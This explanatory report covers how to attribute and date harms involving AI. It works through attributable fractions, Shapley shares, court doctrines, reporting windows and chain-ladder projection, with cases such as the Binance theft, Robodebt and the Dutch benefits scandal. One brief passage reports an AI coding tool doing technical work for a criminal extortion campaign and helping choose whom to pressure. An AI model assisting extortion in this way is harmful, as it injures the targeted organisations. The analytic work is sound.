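But it divides the joint harm by convention. With two causes, it in effect assigns each cause the harm that cause does alone plus half of the 431.9 joint deaths, and nothing in the data supports an equal split over any other. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, leave the split open, using P for the proportion of the joint cases that one party should pay for. They call the choice of P "a legal rather than a scientific problem". With Hammond's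 figures, asbestos is responsible for 8% of the deaths if P is zero, 44% if it is a half and 80% if it is one.

Rothman and Greenland go further and doubt that such a division is meaningful. They describe a breed of fowl that develops yellow legs if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will attribute the yellow legs to the breed, while a farmer who keeps only this breed but uses two kinds of corn will attribute them to the corn, although every case required both. The review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* similarly concludes that nobody can divide the joint effect of asbestos and smoking into separate effects. This seems right as biology, but an insurer still has to bill somebody, and an equal split is at least a rule that both sides can apply without knowing in advance whom it will favour.

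Shapley shares also depend on the study they are calculated from. Only four of the insulators who had never smoked died of lung cancer, so the 58.4 could easily be far off. Steenland and Thun put the 95% range for the effect of asbestos in these men at 1.4 to 13.3 times the normal rate. Over that range, the Shapley share of asbestos runs from 41% to 52%. Using data on other workers changes the share much more. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, which pools 17 studies, finds that asbestos multiplied the odds of lung cancer by 1.70, smoking by 5.65 and the two together by 8.70. These figures reduce the share of asbestos to about 24%, probably because many of the men had breathed in less of it than the insulators.

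An AI tool's share of missed tumours would vary in the same way. If a hospital hires enough radiologists to read every scan carefully, they will catch many of the tool's mistakes, and its share of the late diagnoses will fall even though the software is the same. The tool's share at one hospital is therefore a poor estimate of its share at another.

Averaging over orders is the wrong calculation for some decisions. If a factory's workers have all given up smoking and their risk has returned to that of men who never smoked, removing the asbestos will prevent 47 deaths per 100,000, not the average of 263. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* explains that the order matters when health measures are introduced one after another. A hospital that has already decided to hire more radiologists should likewise ask how much further harm replacing the AI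 tool would prevent once they are hired.

### Harm that came sooner

Attributable fractions have another weakness, even for a harm with a single suspected cause. The usual definitions don't distinguish between two groups of cases, which Greenland and Robins separate. Excess cases would not have happened within the study period without the exposure. Etiologic cases are all those in which the exposure played a causal part, so they include every excess case as well as cases that the exposure only made happen earlier within the period.

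Greenland and Robins give the example of a group of soldiers who were near a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when researchers would have expected 18. Greenland and Robins describe two ways this could have happened.

| | Radiation made every case appear five years earlier | Radiation caused six new cases and affected nobody else |
|---|---|---|
| Cases within 20 years | 24 | 24 |
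| Cases expected without radiation | 18 | 18 |
| Excess fraction | 25% | 25% |
| Share of cases in which radiation played a part | 100% | 25% |

In the first version, six men who fell ill in the last five years would otherwise have fallen ill after the study ended. The other 18 would have had leukaemia within the 20 years anyway, but each lost five healthy years. The analyst couldn't find out how many of the men radiation had harmed by running a larger study, because the excess would be the same in both versions however many soldiers took part. The analyst could decide between the versions only by knowing how radiation causes leukaemia.

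The 43% calculated earlier for the late cancer diagnosis is an excess fraction, so it may understate how many patients the delay harmed. Of the 70 who died within three years, 40 would have died in that time even with prompt treatment, but some of those 40 might have lived a year longer with it. The number of excess deaths also depends on the window. Suppose again that prompt treatment would have kept the woman with the missed tumour alive until September 2027, eighteen months longer than she lived. She counts as an excess death if the window closes three years after her scan, but not if it closes after five, because she would have died before March 2028 in any case.

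Greenland and Robins recommend directly measuring the time lost when timing matters, for example as the average number of years of life lost across the whole group. This requires a good comparison group but no theory about which individuals the exposure harmed. The measure suits AI tools that delay treatment, because in a count of deaths, a patient who lost three weeks of life counts the same as one who lost thirty years.

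### Two ways to count a doubtful cause

Suppose criminals use AI in ten attacks on hospitals, and each attack kills ten people. Investigators estimate that each attack would have had a 40% chance of failing without AI. How many of the 100 deaths should count as dependent on AI?

A threshold rule counts all the deaths from an attack if AI more likely than not made the difference, and none otherwise. The chance that it did is 40%, so the total is 0. A proportional rule multiplies the deaths by that chance, which gives 10 × 10 × 0.4, or 40.

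The proportional rule is clearly better for estimating a total. If the 40% is right and the attacks were independent, there is about a 90% chance that the true number lies between 20 and 60, and less than a 1% chance that it is zero. The threshold rule makes the same error on every attack, so the error in its total grows as attacks are added. It can overcount just as easily, since at 60% it would count all 100 deaths instead of 60. It also magnifies small differences between investigators' estimates. Raising an estimate from 49% to 51% would raise the threshold total from 0 to 100 and the proportional total from 49 to 51.

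The threshold rule makes more sense for a single case, where somebody has to decide whether to file a report or award damages. It also keeps large numbers of weak cases from inflating a count. Under a purely proportional rule, a thousand deaths with a 1% chance of AI involvement each would add ten deaths to the total, even if the 1% was a guess. A sensible compromise is to apply the proportional rule only to cases where the estimate has a stated basis, and to leave the rest out of the total.

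The 40% here is the probability that AI made any difference. It is easily confused with a Shapley share, such as 45%, which divides a harm between two causes even when both were certainly necessary. An analyst can use both. If each attack also needed an unpatched server, the analyst might attribute 10 deaths × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 deaths per attack, to AI. The record should list the probability and the share separately, because a reader who sees only the 2 can't tell whether AI probably had little to do with the attacks or certainly had a fifth of the responsibility for them.

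### What courts have tried

Greenland and Robins discuss both rules as ways of compensating people with cancer, and trace them to proposals that the American senator Orrin Hatch made in the 1980s for victims of radiation. The first would have paid in full if radiation was more than 50% likely to have caused the cancer. The second would have paid every exposed patient the attributable fraction of a full award. Under both proposals, the soldiers' compensation depends on which fraction the court uses. With the excess fraction of 25%, they get nothing under the first and a quarter of a full award each under the second. If radiation hastened all 24 cases, every man has a claim to full payment under both.

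Many American courts use a version of the threshold rule called doubling of risk. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, more than half of the cases among exposed patients are excess cases, so a court can find it more likely than not that the exposure caused any one of them. In *Young v. Memorial Hermann Hospital System* (2009), a federal appeals court held that Texas law requires such a doubling. Under this rule, people whose risk rose by less get no compensation. In the hypothetical group of 100 cancer patients, the late diagnosis raised deaths from 40 to 70, which is less than double, so all 70 families would lose. If it had raised deaths to 81, all 81 families could win, including the 40 whose relatives would have died anyway.

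Hastened disease is a further problem for the doubling rule, because a court that relies on the excess fraction will underestimate the chance that the exposure harmed the plaintiff. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on an American law blog, disputes this objection, arguing that epidemiologists can calculate the risk separately for each period after exposure. That helps when an exposure's effect is concentrated in a few years, but it does not remove the problem. In another of Greenland and Robins's examples, an exposure halves everyone's remaining life, and the death rate is twice the normal one at every moment. A court would then calculate a 50% chance that the exposure was responsible in every period, and would never find it more likely than not, although the exposure hastened every death.

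Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumours years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't find out which of them had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. Over many cases, each company should pay for roughly the harm it did, although most of the money in any one case comes from companies that didn't make the pills involved.

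This method could help someone divide the losses from AI-written scams among developers without knowing which model wrote each scam. But market share would be a poor guide, because AI models differ in how readily they help with fraud, whereas the pills were nearly identical. A developer with 30% of the users might have 5% of the fraudsters or 60%. The method also assumes that some company's product caused the harm, which is often uncertain in a scam.

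The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, went furthest in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that can take decades to appear. Doctors could not establish whose asbestos had started the disease, but the court held each employer liable because it had materially increased the risk.

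In *Barker v Corus* (2006) the judges limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, so a victim whose former employers had gone bankrupt bore part of the loss. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, and a victim of that disease can now recover full damages from any one of the liable employers. An employer responsible for a tenth of the exposure may have to pay the whole sum, and can recover the rest only if the other employers or their insurers still exist.

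Someone counting harms doesn't have to choose between leaving a victim uncompensated and overcharging an employer, because no money changes hands. They can list the whole death under each contributing cause, with the estimated shares beside it. But the shares that courts assign aren't evidence of how much each cause contributed. Parliament made the British employer pay in full so that sick workers would get their money, however much of the disease its asbestos caused. Greenland and Robins noted in 1988 that American courts usually made asbestos companies pay lung cancer victims in full even if the victims had smoked.

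### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the company's investigation found that a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's own AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of the engineers who looked after its wallets.

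News headlines tended to name only one of these causes. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) named the interview. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026), published a day later, named vibe coding, which means letting an AI write one's software. Someone who classified the theft by a single headline could attribute all of it to AI or none of it.

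The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. Segal saw the change as the victim's use of AI, not the attacker's. The theft therefore belongs with cases in which intruders got in through a company's own AI, and is poor evidence that AI has made hackers more capable. But Segal's observation doesn't establish the tool's share of the harm, because a step can be new without being necessary, and the oldest step may have mattered just as much.

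If the download, the recruitment ruse and the AI tool were all necessary for the theft, the attributable fraction of each is 100%, and the Shapley division gives each a third, or $2.1 billion. Adding a fourth necessary condition, such as the lack of a final check on large transfers, reduces AI's share to a quarter, or about $1.6 billion. Splitting the recruitment ruse into a first contact and an interview then reduces it to a fifth, which is $840 million less than the original third, although nobody has learned anything new about the theft. The researchers who studied asbestos and smoking had a death rate for each combination of causes, but the theft is a single event, and AI's share depends mostly on how many causes the analyst divides it into.

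The attackers may also have had other ways to reach the engineers. They had been patient enough to spend months on the operation, and they might have found another route by Christmas. In that case, the AI tool only made the theft happen sooner. It would still be a contributing cause, and an etiologic one in Greenland and Robins's terms, but it would have added nothing to the amount stolen over a year. If the attackers could have hijacked any internal program with the same access, the tool's access mattered more than the fact that it was an AI.

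An accurate entry would therefore record a $6.3 billion theft with AI as a contributing cause, and give no figure for the part that depended on AI. A proportional estimate, which multiplies the loss by the chance that the theft would have failed without the tool, is no better at present. If that chance is between 10% and 90%, the estimate ranges from $0.6 billion to $5.7 billion, and even those limits are guesses.

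The amount stolen and the amount customers lost are different harms, so the size of the harm also depends on which one is counted. EconoTimes reports that Binance had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. That presumably protects customers, but it doesn't mean that anyone recovered the stolen money.

### An extortion campaign

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a threat report describing a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. The AI did much of the technical work and helped the criminal decide whom to pressure and how. Anthropic thought one person could now do what had previously taken a team.

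The attacker used AI here, and its main effect was probably to increase the number of victims. If the criminal could have attacked only five organisations in the same period without AI, then 12 of the 17 attacks are excess cases, and the attributable fraction is 12 ÷ 17, or 71%. As with the phone fraudster's victims, if those five would have been chosen at random from the 17, each organisation has a 71% chance of having been attacked because of AI. A threshold rule would count all 17 attacks, and a proportional rule would count 12. But the criminal might have attacked an organisation with especially valuable data first even without AI, so applying 71% to its losses would be a mistake.

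The calculation also assumes that no other criminal would have attacked the same organisations. If a rival group would have got into one of them a month later, this campaign hastened the harm without adding to the yearly total. The attack would still belong on a list of incidents, because the attackers are responsible for it either way, but the difference matters to someone estimating how much AI has increased extortion overall.

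The financial harm is even harder to work out. Ransom demands don't measure losses, because victims may bargain or refuse to pay, and an organisation that pays nothing can still spend heavily on lawyers and repairs. Anthropic could see what the criminal did with its tool but not necessarily what each victim lost. Multiplying the total demanded by 71% would produce a precise number with very little evidence to support it.

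### Evidence for AI's share

The best evidence would come from comparing similar attacks with and without AI. A researcher could give two groups of equally skilled testers the same practice network and let only one group use an AI tool. If 30% of attempts succeed with AI and 18% succeed without it, at least 12 in every 30 successes with AI, or 40%, depended on it. A figure like the 40% in the ten hospital attacks could come from such a test. It would still be an excess fraction, so it would leave out attacks that AI only made faster, unless the researcher also recorded how long each one took. Testers may also give up sooner than criminals who expect to make millions, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

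Criminals' own records can help divide the harm from a real campaign among its causes. If a gang claimed two victims a month before it started using AI and eight a month afterwards, AI might account for six of the eight. The case would be considerably stronger if the number fell back to two after the developer closed the gang's account. If it stayed at eight, the gang might not have needed AI, or might have switched to another company's model. Investigators would need to know which, because if the gang switched, AI in general made a large difference even though this developer's product made little.

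For a single theft such as Binance's, logs are the most important evidence. They might show that the attackers tried for weeks to reach the engineers and succeeded only after they took over the AI tool, which would make it likely that the theft depended on the tool. Or they might show another route that the attackers could have used. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, reports that the company has rebuilt its systems, so finding the answer may depend on whether it first kept a copy of the old ones.

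An analyst with a measured comparison should usually publish a range, and say how much of it comes from chance and how much from the choice of rule for dividing the harm. For the insulators who smoked, the range of 8% to 80% for asbestos comes entirely from the choice of how to divide the joint deaths, so more data would not narrow it. For the ten hospital attacks, the range of 20 to 60 deaths comes from chance, and it would be wider if the 40% were uncertain. Where nobody has made a comparison, as with the Binance theft, the analyst should record AI's share as "not estimated".

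## Dating a harm and allowing for late reports

After deciding how much of a harm to attribute to AI, an analyst still has to assign the harm to a year. The analyst could count the woman with the missed tumour under 2023, when the tool cleared her scan; under 2025, when a doctor found the cancer; or under 2026, when she died and an editor added her case to a public database. All three are defensible, but a yearly chart is very hard to interpret if it dates some harms one way and some another.

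### Action, injury or report

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's AI tool misses tumours in 12 patients in 2023, and its maker fixes the fault that December. All 12 patients die because of the delayed diagnosis, two in 2024, four in 2025 and six in 2026. Nobody suspects the tool until late 2026, when the hospital reviews its old scans and reports all 12 deaths at once.

| Year | Dated by the tool's error | Dated by the death | Dated by the report |
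|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Engineers need the first column because it links each death to the version of the tool that was running and shows that the repair worked. Its drawback is that the counts for past years are never final. A chart drawn in 2025 would have shown no deaths for 2023, which turned out to be the worst year.

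Dating each harm by the year of death makes the figures comparable with ordinary mortality statistics, which are also dated that way. But the series keeps rising for three years after the repair, so anyone who read it as a measure of the tool's current safety would conclude that the repair had made things worse.

The last column never needs revising, which is convenient for a press release. It mostly measures when the hospital got round to looking.

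Liability insurers sell policies on two of these bases. An occurrence policy pays for harm that happens during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. A claims-made policy pays for claims that arrive during the year. Many American insurers of doctors switched to claims-made policies in the 1970s because they could not price claims that might arrive a decade later.

For a public series about harm to people, the date of the injury seems the best default, since that is when somebody became worse off. The date of the AI system's action is better for comparing versions of a product. The report date is a poor basis for a chart, but an analyst needs it to estimate how many harms from recent years have not yet been reported.

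### The AI Incident Database's order of preference

Each entry in the AI Incident Database has one main date. The guide by Atherton and McGregor tells editors to use the first of these that they can establish:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. in a continuing episode, the date when harm first occurred
3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, with a note explaining the choice
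5. the date of the first public report of harm
6. the publication date of the source on which the editor based the entry

The first step is less clear when the harm is slow. In one of the guide's examples, a vehicle hits an object, and the AI system's action and the injury happen together. In another, a lawyer files a defective motion. The "event" there is the use of the AI's output, and the client may not suffer for months. An editor who followed the lawyer example would date the missed tumour to March 2023, while one who followed the crash example might choose the date of the diagnosis or the death.

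The later steps can shift a harm's recorded date by years. If the only source for the woman's case were a newspaper article that gave no dates, the entry would go under November 2026. The date field alone doesn't show which of the six steps an editor used, so someone who downloads the data may be comparing injuries in one year with lawsuits in another. The guide requires editors to explain a lawsuit date, but they can choose whether to note a long gap between event and entry. It also advises them to save the sentence from the source that ties the event to a date, which takes a few seconds and lets a later analyst check the choice.

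### One event that becomes several

The OECD's monitor builds its incidents from clusters of news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software adds new articles to an event for four days, to catch the peak of coverage, and articles that appear later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". As a safeguard, the software finds the ten existing events whose summaries are most similar to each new event's, and uses a language model to check whether any of these events belong together. This should catch some late articles, but a summary of a court settlement may not look much like a summary of a death two years earlier.

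Four days is long enough to capture most coverage of a robotaxi crash but far too short for a death that leads to a lawsuit. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and the lawsuit against Character.AI over his death made news in October 2024, May 2025 and January 2026. If the safeguard failed each time, his death could appear as three incidents in three different years, none dated to the month he died.

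The monitor may therefore count a slow harm several times if it goes to court. Since the monitor's dates follow the news, its monthly series roughly tracks when harms were reported, not when they happened.

### How long other fields keep counting

Statisticians and lawyers had to decide how long after an event to keep counting its harms long before anyone kept lists of AI incidents. In most countries, a person injured in a road crash counts as a road death only if they die within 30 days of the crash. European transport statisticians convert counts that use other limits to this standard by multiplying those with a 24-hour limit by 1.30, those with a seven-day limit by 1.08 and those with a one-year limit by 0.97.

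The 30-day window for counting road deaths misses only about 3% of the people who die within a year of a crash, and the figures are nearly final a month after the calendar year ends. The window works because crash injuries usually kill quickly and the date of the crash is known. A less obvious weakness is that better intensive care can delay a death from day 20 to day 40, which makes the roads look safer even though the patient still died.

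The World Health Organization counts a death as maternal if a woman dies during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, and only if the pregnancy or its treatment caused or worsened the fatal condition. The causal test excludes unrelated deaths within that period, such as those from a car crash. A separate category, late maternal death, covers later deaths up to one year after the pregnancy ends. This lets researchers study them while keeping the main count comparable with older figures.

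The shorter window misses some causes of death more than others. In Britain, suicide is the leading direct cause of maternal deaths between six weeks and a year after pregnancy, so a country that published only the 42-day figure would underestimate the danger of mental illness. A short window for AI harms would be similarly biased, since it would include nearly all deaths in robotaxi crashes but few that follow months of conversation with a chatbot.

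### The year-and-a-day rule

For centuries, English law conclusively presumed that an act had not caused a death if the victim lived for more than a year and a day afterwards. Hong Kong inherited the rule, and its Law Reform Commission suggests that it may have started as a presumption in favour of a causal link and only later become a ban on finding one (HKLRC). The rule gave defendants certainty at a time when doctors could seldom trace a late death to an old wound.

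Life support made the year-and-a-day rule absurd, because doctors could keep a victim alive past the deadline. The Independent's *Move to end year-and-a-day rule for murder* describes the case of Michael Gibson, a young man attacked outside a nightclub. Doctors kept him on life support for 16 months before he died in 1993, so the rule excluded a charge of murder or manslaughter, and his attacker got two years in prison for grievous bodily harm. HKLRC's *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (1997) raises the same objection and recommends abolishing the rule.

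The UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* abolished the rule but still requires the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, to prosecute if the injury came more than three years before the death. Someone counting AI harms could similarly ask for better evidence for cases that arrive after a certain date, instead of refusing them.

A window also needs a clear starting point. New Zealand kept the rule for another two decades, and Scoop's *Medieval law axed* reports that the justice minister saw it as a potential obstacle to prosecuting anyone over the CTV building, which collapsed in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The victims died in the collapse or soon afterwards, so a limit that ran from their injuries would not have prevented a prosecution. But engineers had designed the building in 1986, so a limit that ran from the design would have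 expired long before the collapse. With an AI tool, whether a harm falls within a one-year window can likewise depend on whether the year runs from the error or the injury. The puzzling 30-day result in the ransomware study also depended partly on whether the days ran from admission or discharge.

### England's 28-day rule for COVID-19

Until August 2020, Public Health England counted anyone who died after testing positive for COVID-19 as a COVID-19 death, whatever the cause and however long after the test. Someone who recovered in April and died of an unrelated stroke in July was included. On 12 August, the agency limited the headline figure to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, which reduced England's total by 5,377, from 42,072 to 36,695 (Heneghan and Oke, 2020, *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*).

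The total fell by only 13%, but the figure for July fell by 72%, from 2,086 to 574. By July there were few new infections and a large and growing number of people who had once tested positive, so a growing share of the deaths counted under the old method had other causes. A count with no time limit and no test of cause will drift upwards in this way even if the danger has passed.

The new limit also excluded real COVID-19 deaths. A statistician who had reviewed the change for the agency told the Science Media Centre that death certificates mentioned COVID-19 in 48% of 1,150 deaths that came 43 to 60 days after the test, and in about 30% of 1,200 deaths that came later. In those two groups alone, the 28-day rule excluded roughly 900 deaths with COVID-19 on the certificate and about 1,400 without it.

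Public Health England's *Behind the headlines counting COVID-19 deaths* (2020) also gives a second measure, which includes any death within 60 days and any later death with COVID-19 on the certificate. This measure reduced the total by only 1,668. According to the UK government, 96% of the deaths counted under the old method met this definition and 88% met the 28-day definition. The second measure is slower because it requires waiting for death certificates, but it is the better model for AI harms because a late case can still be counted if evidence specific to that case supports it.

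The statistician suggested plotting the deaths in three tiers, by how long after the test they occurred. Anyone who dislikes the official window can then add or remove a tier.

### Why asbestos defeats every window

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, typically appears 20 to 50 years after a person breathes in asbestos. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999 but still recorded more than 2,000 mesothelioma deaths a year in the early 2020s. A count limited to deaths within 30 days, 42 days or a year and a day of exposure would exclude all of them.

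A 50-year window would include most cases of asbestos disease, but nearly every exposed worker becomes ill with something over 50 years, so the window would no longer help to separate asbestos disease from other illnesses. Many of the workers also handled asbestos for their whole careers, so there is no obvious day to start counting from.

Officials can count mesothelioma cases caused by asbestos despite the delay because asbestos causes most cases, so the diagnosis is good evidence of the cause. Lung cancer is harder to attribute, and researchers can usually only estimate how many cases asbestos contributed to, as Hammond and his colleagues did for the insulators. AI harms also differ in how clearly they indicate their cause. A legal brief that cites nonexistent court cases strongly suggests that someone used a chatbot, even if nobody notices for five years. But a rejected loan application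 looks the same whether software or a bank clerk was at fault, and if nobody kept the records, no reporting window, however long, will help identify the cause.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Its software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would spread her A$13,000 across the year as A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income in every fortnight for which she had claimed. She then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

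The government tried the method in 2015 and automated it in 2016. Discrepancy letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. People began to suffer almost at once from debts they did not owe, calls from debt collectors and fear of both.

The harm was not recognized on a single date. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not fit the law. A tribunal member ruled against it in 2017. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023.

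The totals also changed, partly because officials and judges were counting different things. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million collected on 470,000 debts. In June 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful demands at A$1.76 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid a total of A$751 million. The 470,000 figure counts debts and the 433,000 figure counts people, so the lower number doesn't show that the harm had shrunk. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, nearly six years after it had stopped the practice.

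The deaths are much harder to count. Official figures released in 2019 showed that 2,030 people had died after receiving a letter between July 2016 and October 2018. Like England's first COVID-19 count, this figure includes deaths from any cause, and some people in any group of several hundred thousand will die within two years. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Those deaths need the kind of individual investigation a coroner carries out.

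It is doubtful that Robodebt belongs in an AI count, because its central calculation was a division by 26. The OECD's definition of AI requires a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and the introduction to the EU AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The AI Incident Database, which defines AI more broadly, includes Robodebt. Including it adds one to a count of incidents but more than 400,000 to a count of victims. A separate label for automated decisions that do not involve AI would let users see the totals with and without them.

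### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch case, by contrast, the software clearly was AI, but much of the harm may have had other causes. In 2013 the tax authority began using a model trained on past applications for childcare benefits to give new applications a risk score. Officials checked those with high scores. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents whom officials judged to have broken the rules often had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

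The wrongful demands started before the model was introduced in 2013, and the compensation scheme covers cases back to 2005. For years, officials made parents repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake or a missing contribution. A separate fraud team investigated all the parents who used certain childminding agencies. A family that lost its benefits in 2010 cannot have been harmed by the model, and a family caught by the fraud team may not have been either. The total number of victims is therefore an upper limit on the number whose harm the model contributed to, and the true number is probably much lower.

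That total has grown greatly since 2017. The national ombudsman's report of August that year concerned 232 families. Journalists uncovered more of the scandal from 2018, and a parliamentary committee condemned the authorities in December 2020. When the government resigned over the affair in January 2021, the usual estimate was about 26,000 parents. By 2025, nearly 70,000 had applied for redress and the authorities had accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims. Part of the increase came because every accepted parent received at least €30,000 from 2021, which gave parents more reason to come forward.

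The count of children taken into care rose in the same way. Statistics Netherlands first counted 1,115 children of affected parents, then raised the figure to 1,675 in 2022 after covering another year and more recognised families. When it later compared these families with similar ones, it found no evidence that the benefits affair had made child protection measures more likely. The affair may still have contributed in particular families, but this finding is a good reason not to count all 1,675 placements as part of the harm.

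No single date covers the harm in either scandal. If an editor uses the year harm first occurred, all 433,000 people in the Australian case are counted in the scheme's first year or two, including those who received a letter in 2019. To count victims by year, an analyst needs the number of new debts or demands in each year.

### Projecting harms that nobody has reported yet

The most recent years in any chart are incomplete because some harms from those years have not been recorded yet. Insurers have the same problem, because they must set aside money for accidents that have already happened but for which they have not yet received a claim. They call these claims "incurred but not reported". The most common way to estimate them, the chain-ladder method, needs only a small table and some multiplication.

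Suppose a database dates harms by injury and keeps a record of when each one was added. At the end of 2025, its cumulative totals are:

| Year of harm | After one year-end | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 60 | 66 |
| 2024 | 50 | 75 | |
| 2025 | 70 | | |

The first row means that editors had recorded 40 harms from 2023 by the end of that year, 60 by the end of 2024 and 66 by the end of 2025. The calculation has three steps:

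1. Find how much a year's total grows between its first and second year-end. For 2023 and 2024 together, it grew from 40 + 50 = 90 to 60 + 75 = 135, a factor of 1.5.
2. Do the same for the second and third year-ends. Only 2023 is old enough, and it grew from 60 to 66, a factor of 1.1.
3. Multiply each incomplete year by the factors it has yet to go through. For 2024 this gives 75 × 1.1 = 82.5, or about 83. For 2025 it gives 70 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 115.5, or about 116.

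The latest recorded totals are 66, 75 and 70, which look like a small fall in 2025. The projected totals are 66, 83 and 116, a rise of 40% in the last year. Comparing 2024 and 2025 at the same age shows the same rise without projections, since the first column goes from 50 to 70.

Late reporting distorts trends in incident data because the latest year is always missing the most reports. It therefore doesn't cancel out like the biases in a common argument made by Mengesha and colleagues, who reason that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. Analysts should correct for late reporting, or compare counts taken equally long after each year ended, before they calculate a trend.

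The projected 116 for 2025 is uncertain. Even if reports arrive independently and both factors are exactly right, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 99 to 132. The factors are also inexact. The 1.1 is based on six late reports from a single year, and if there had been three or twelve, the projection would be 110 or 126.

For very recent years, insurers often use the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which relies less on the first few reports. If a year's total eventually grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65, then 1 ÷ 1.65, or about 61%, of the reports have arrived by the first year-end and 39% are still to come. An analyst who had expected 90 harms in 2025, based for example on growth in use of the systems, would add 39% of 90 to the 70 already recorded, which gives about 105. The result depends heavily on the expected 90, so the method is an improvement only if that figure has a good basis.

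### When the projection fails

The method assumes that harms from 2025 will reach the database at the same pace as earlier ones. It fails most seriously when reporting habits change. Suppose 2025 will eventually total about 83 harms, the same as 2024, but a new hotline or a burst of press attention brought in reports sooner, so editors recorded 70 harms by the end of the year instead of 50. The method would still multiply 70 by 1.65 and predict 116 harms, about 33 too many.

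The same 70 can also result from people now reporting harms that they would once have kept to themselves. The database may then really end up with 116 entries for 2025, as projected, even though harm has not increased. The chain-ladder method predicts only how many entries a database will eventually contain, so it leaves out harms that nobody ever reports.

Analysts can sometimes detect the first kind of change by comparing delays month by month. If half of the harms from early 2024 took more than six months to appear and only a fifth of those from early 2025 did, reports are coming in faster and the old factors are too high. The second kind is harder to detect because the delays may stay the same. A survey that asks people whether they were harmed and whether they told anyone would help detect it.

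AI reporting habits change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some account for a growing share of coverage while others fluctuate or decline. The OECD also changed how it classifies events in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older ones, so a growth factor that spans the change would combine real growth in reports with the effects of the change in classification. If one kind of harm takes much longer to surface than another, each needs its own table. Otherwise, a year with more missed tumours, which surface later, and fewer car crashes will get factors that are too low.

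The table also leaves out reports that take longer to arrive than the period it covers. The example treats 66 as the final figure for 2023, although reports about that year could arrive in 2030. Dating a harm by the AI system's action makes this worse, because the delay then includes the latency as well as the wait for a report. Insurers had this problem with asbestos. Claims on policies from decades earlier helped cause the losses that nearly destroyed the Lloyd's of London insurance market around 1990, and a table built from the first few years of those policies would have predicted almost none of those claims.

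The method also cannot predict a scandal. The Dutch total rose from 232 families to more than 40,000 parents because journalists, members of parliament and the victims forced the authorities to look, and no table of earlier reports would have implied a 170-fold increase. Projection is reasonable for a steady flow of small, similar cases, but for large hidden ones an analyst can only note that the counts for recent years may omit them.

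### The EU's deadlines

New legal duties could speed up reporting, but the EU's deadlines all start when a company learns of a problem. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the deadline runs from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines that run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident.

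| Type of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most powerful general-purpose models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, affecting people in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

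These are the latest permitted dates, and Article 73 requires a report sooner if the provider has already established a likely link. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, deployers should tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties.

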